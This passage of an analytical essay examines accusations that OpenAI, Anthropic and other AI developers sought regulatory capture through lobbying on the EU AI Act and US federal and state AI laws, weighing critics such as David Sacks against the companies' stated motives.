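The best-documented case of a developer privately changing a law involves OpenAI. In 2022 it gave European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the proposed AI Act. *Time* obtained the paper and reported in June 2023 that several changes OpenAI wanted had appeared in the text the European Parliament approved. Altman was publicly calling for regulation in spring 2023. The episode meets part of the test for corrosive capture, since OpenAI made a request and the text moved toward it. But Parliament also added new duties for developers of large models, and other companies wanted changes similar to OpenAI's.

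American examples are less conclusive. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House to curb state AI laws, and two months later the House passed the moratorium. This sequence fits capture at least as well as anything in Anthropic's state-level record, but the request was public, many other companies made it too, and the Senate killed the proposal. On September 29, 2026, the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen contrast the accord with the lack of new laws or real enforcement.

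Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) catalogued how large AI companies influence regulation. The narratives they most often found used to justify capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. This suggests that loud warnings about danger may be a poor sign of regulatory capture. Sacks has used all three narratives against Anthropic. That doesn't make him wrong, because companies can use a true argument for selfish reasons, but the same defence applies to Anthropic's warnings about danger.

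Closeness to officials can also matter more than written rules. Goldman (2026) described warnings about "industrial capture" during the Pentagon dispute, when a few executives and officials were settling how the military would use AI. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, described the administration's approach as "a supply chain designation for the recalcitrant, a contract for the compliant." If that is accurate, OpenAI gained more from official discretion in February 2026 than Anthropic did, though replacing an unwilling supplier with a willing one is also normal in procurement.

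### The charge widens in 2026

The accusation began to spread to OpenAI in the summer. In July OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios reported that critics including Sacks saw a risk of regulatory capture in the extra scrutiny. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* described the alliance. On the right, the Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* accused both companies of seeking regulatory favours, but *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, also in the Examiner, still blamed Anthropic in particular.

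The wider charge became common because of Amodei's September essay and his competitors' quick endorsement of it. From the left, Noah's warning named both companies, and Hanley and Rao aimed their attack on the antitrust exemption at "Big AI" as a whole. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a conservative column in The Alpena News, compared the industry to the airlines and their friendly regulator. The copy in The Patriot Post told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel."

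Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word because big business created the regulations and so had no need to capture them. This fairly describes Anthropic's leaked bill, but not the California and New York laws, which began with legislators and advocacy groups.

Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, officials in Washington regarded the current AI leaders in general as a political liability. After the companies' statements of November 30, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might just want to block new competitors. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, but this overlooks how much his rivals had said along the same lines that day.

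OpenAI's experience is the best available test of why a company attracts this charge. The company drew the accusation in 2023 while asking for licences, largely escaped it in 2025 while resisting state rules, and drew it again in 2026 as it moved back toward binding limits. Altman was on good terms with Trump for much of that last period, and sat beside him at the G7 summit in the summer of 2026. The pattern suggests that critics allege capture more because a large developer asks for rules than because of its partisan ties. Anthropic was the most exposed in October 2025 because it was then the major developer most willing to support such rules.

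Sacks doesn't fit the pattern as well. After the November statements, he again called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," arguing that big labs could afford the fixed costs but the rules would fail for the many small custom models businesses use. Amodei's measures cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would reach those models only if Congress wrote a much broader law. Altman and Brockman had called for limits the same day. Sacks may have singled out Amodei because his plan was more detailed, or because of their long quarrel.

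According to Fortune, Sacks had said in August that the quarrel was about power, and that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute while Sacks himself thought it was too powerful to centralise. This serious disagreement could explain Sacks's persistence even if party loyalty and money played no part. Amodei had already written, in a post answering the investor Gavin Baker, that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. How much Sacks's investments, his politics or Anthropic's links to effective altruism added to his hostility is still guesswork.
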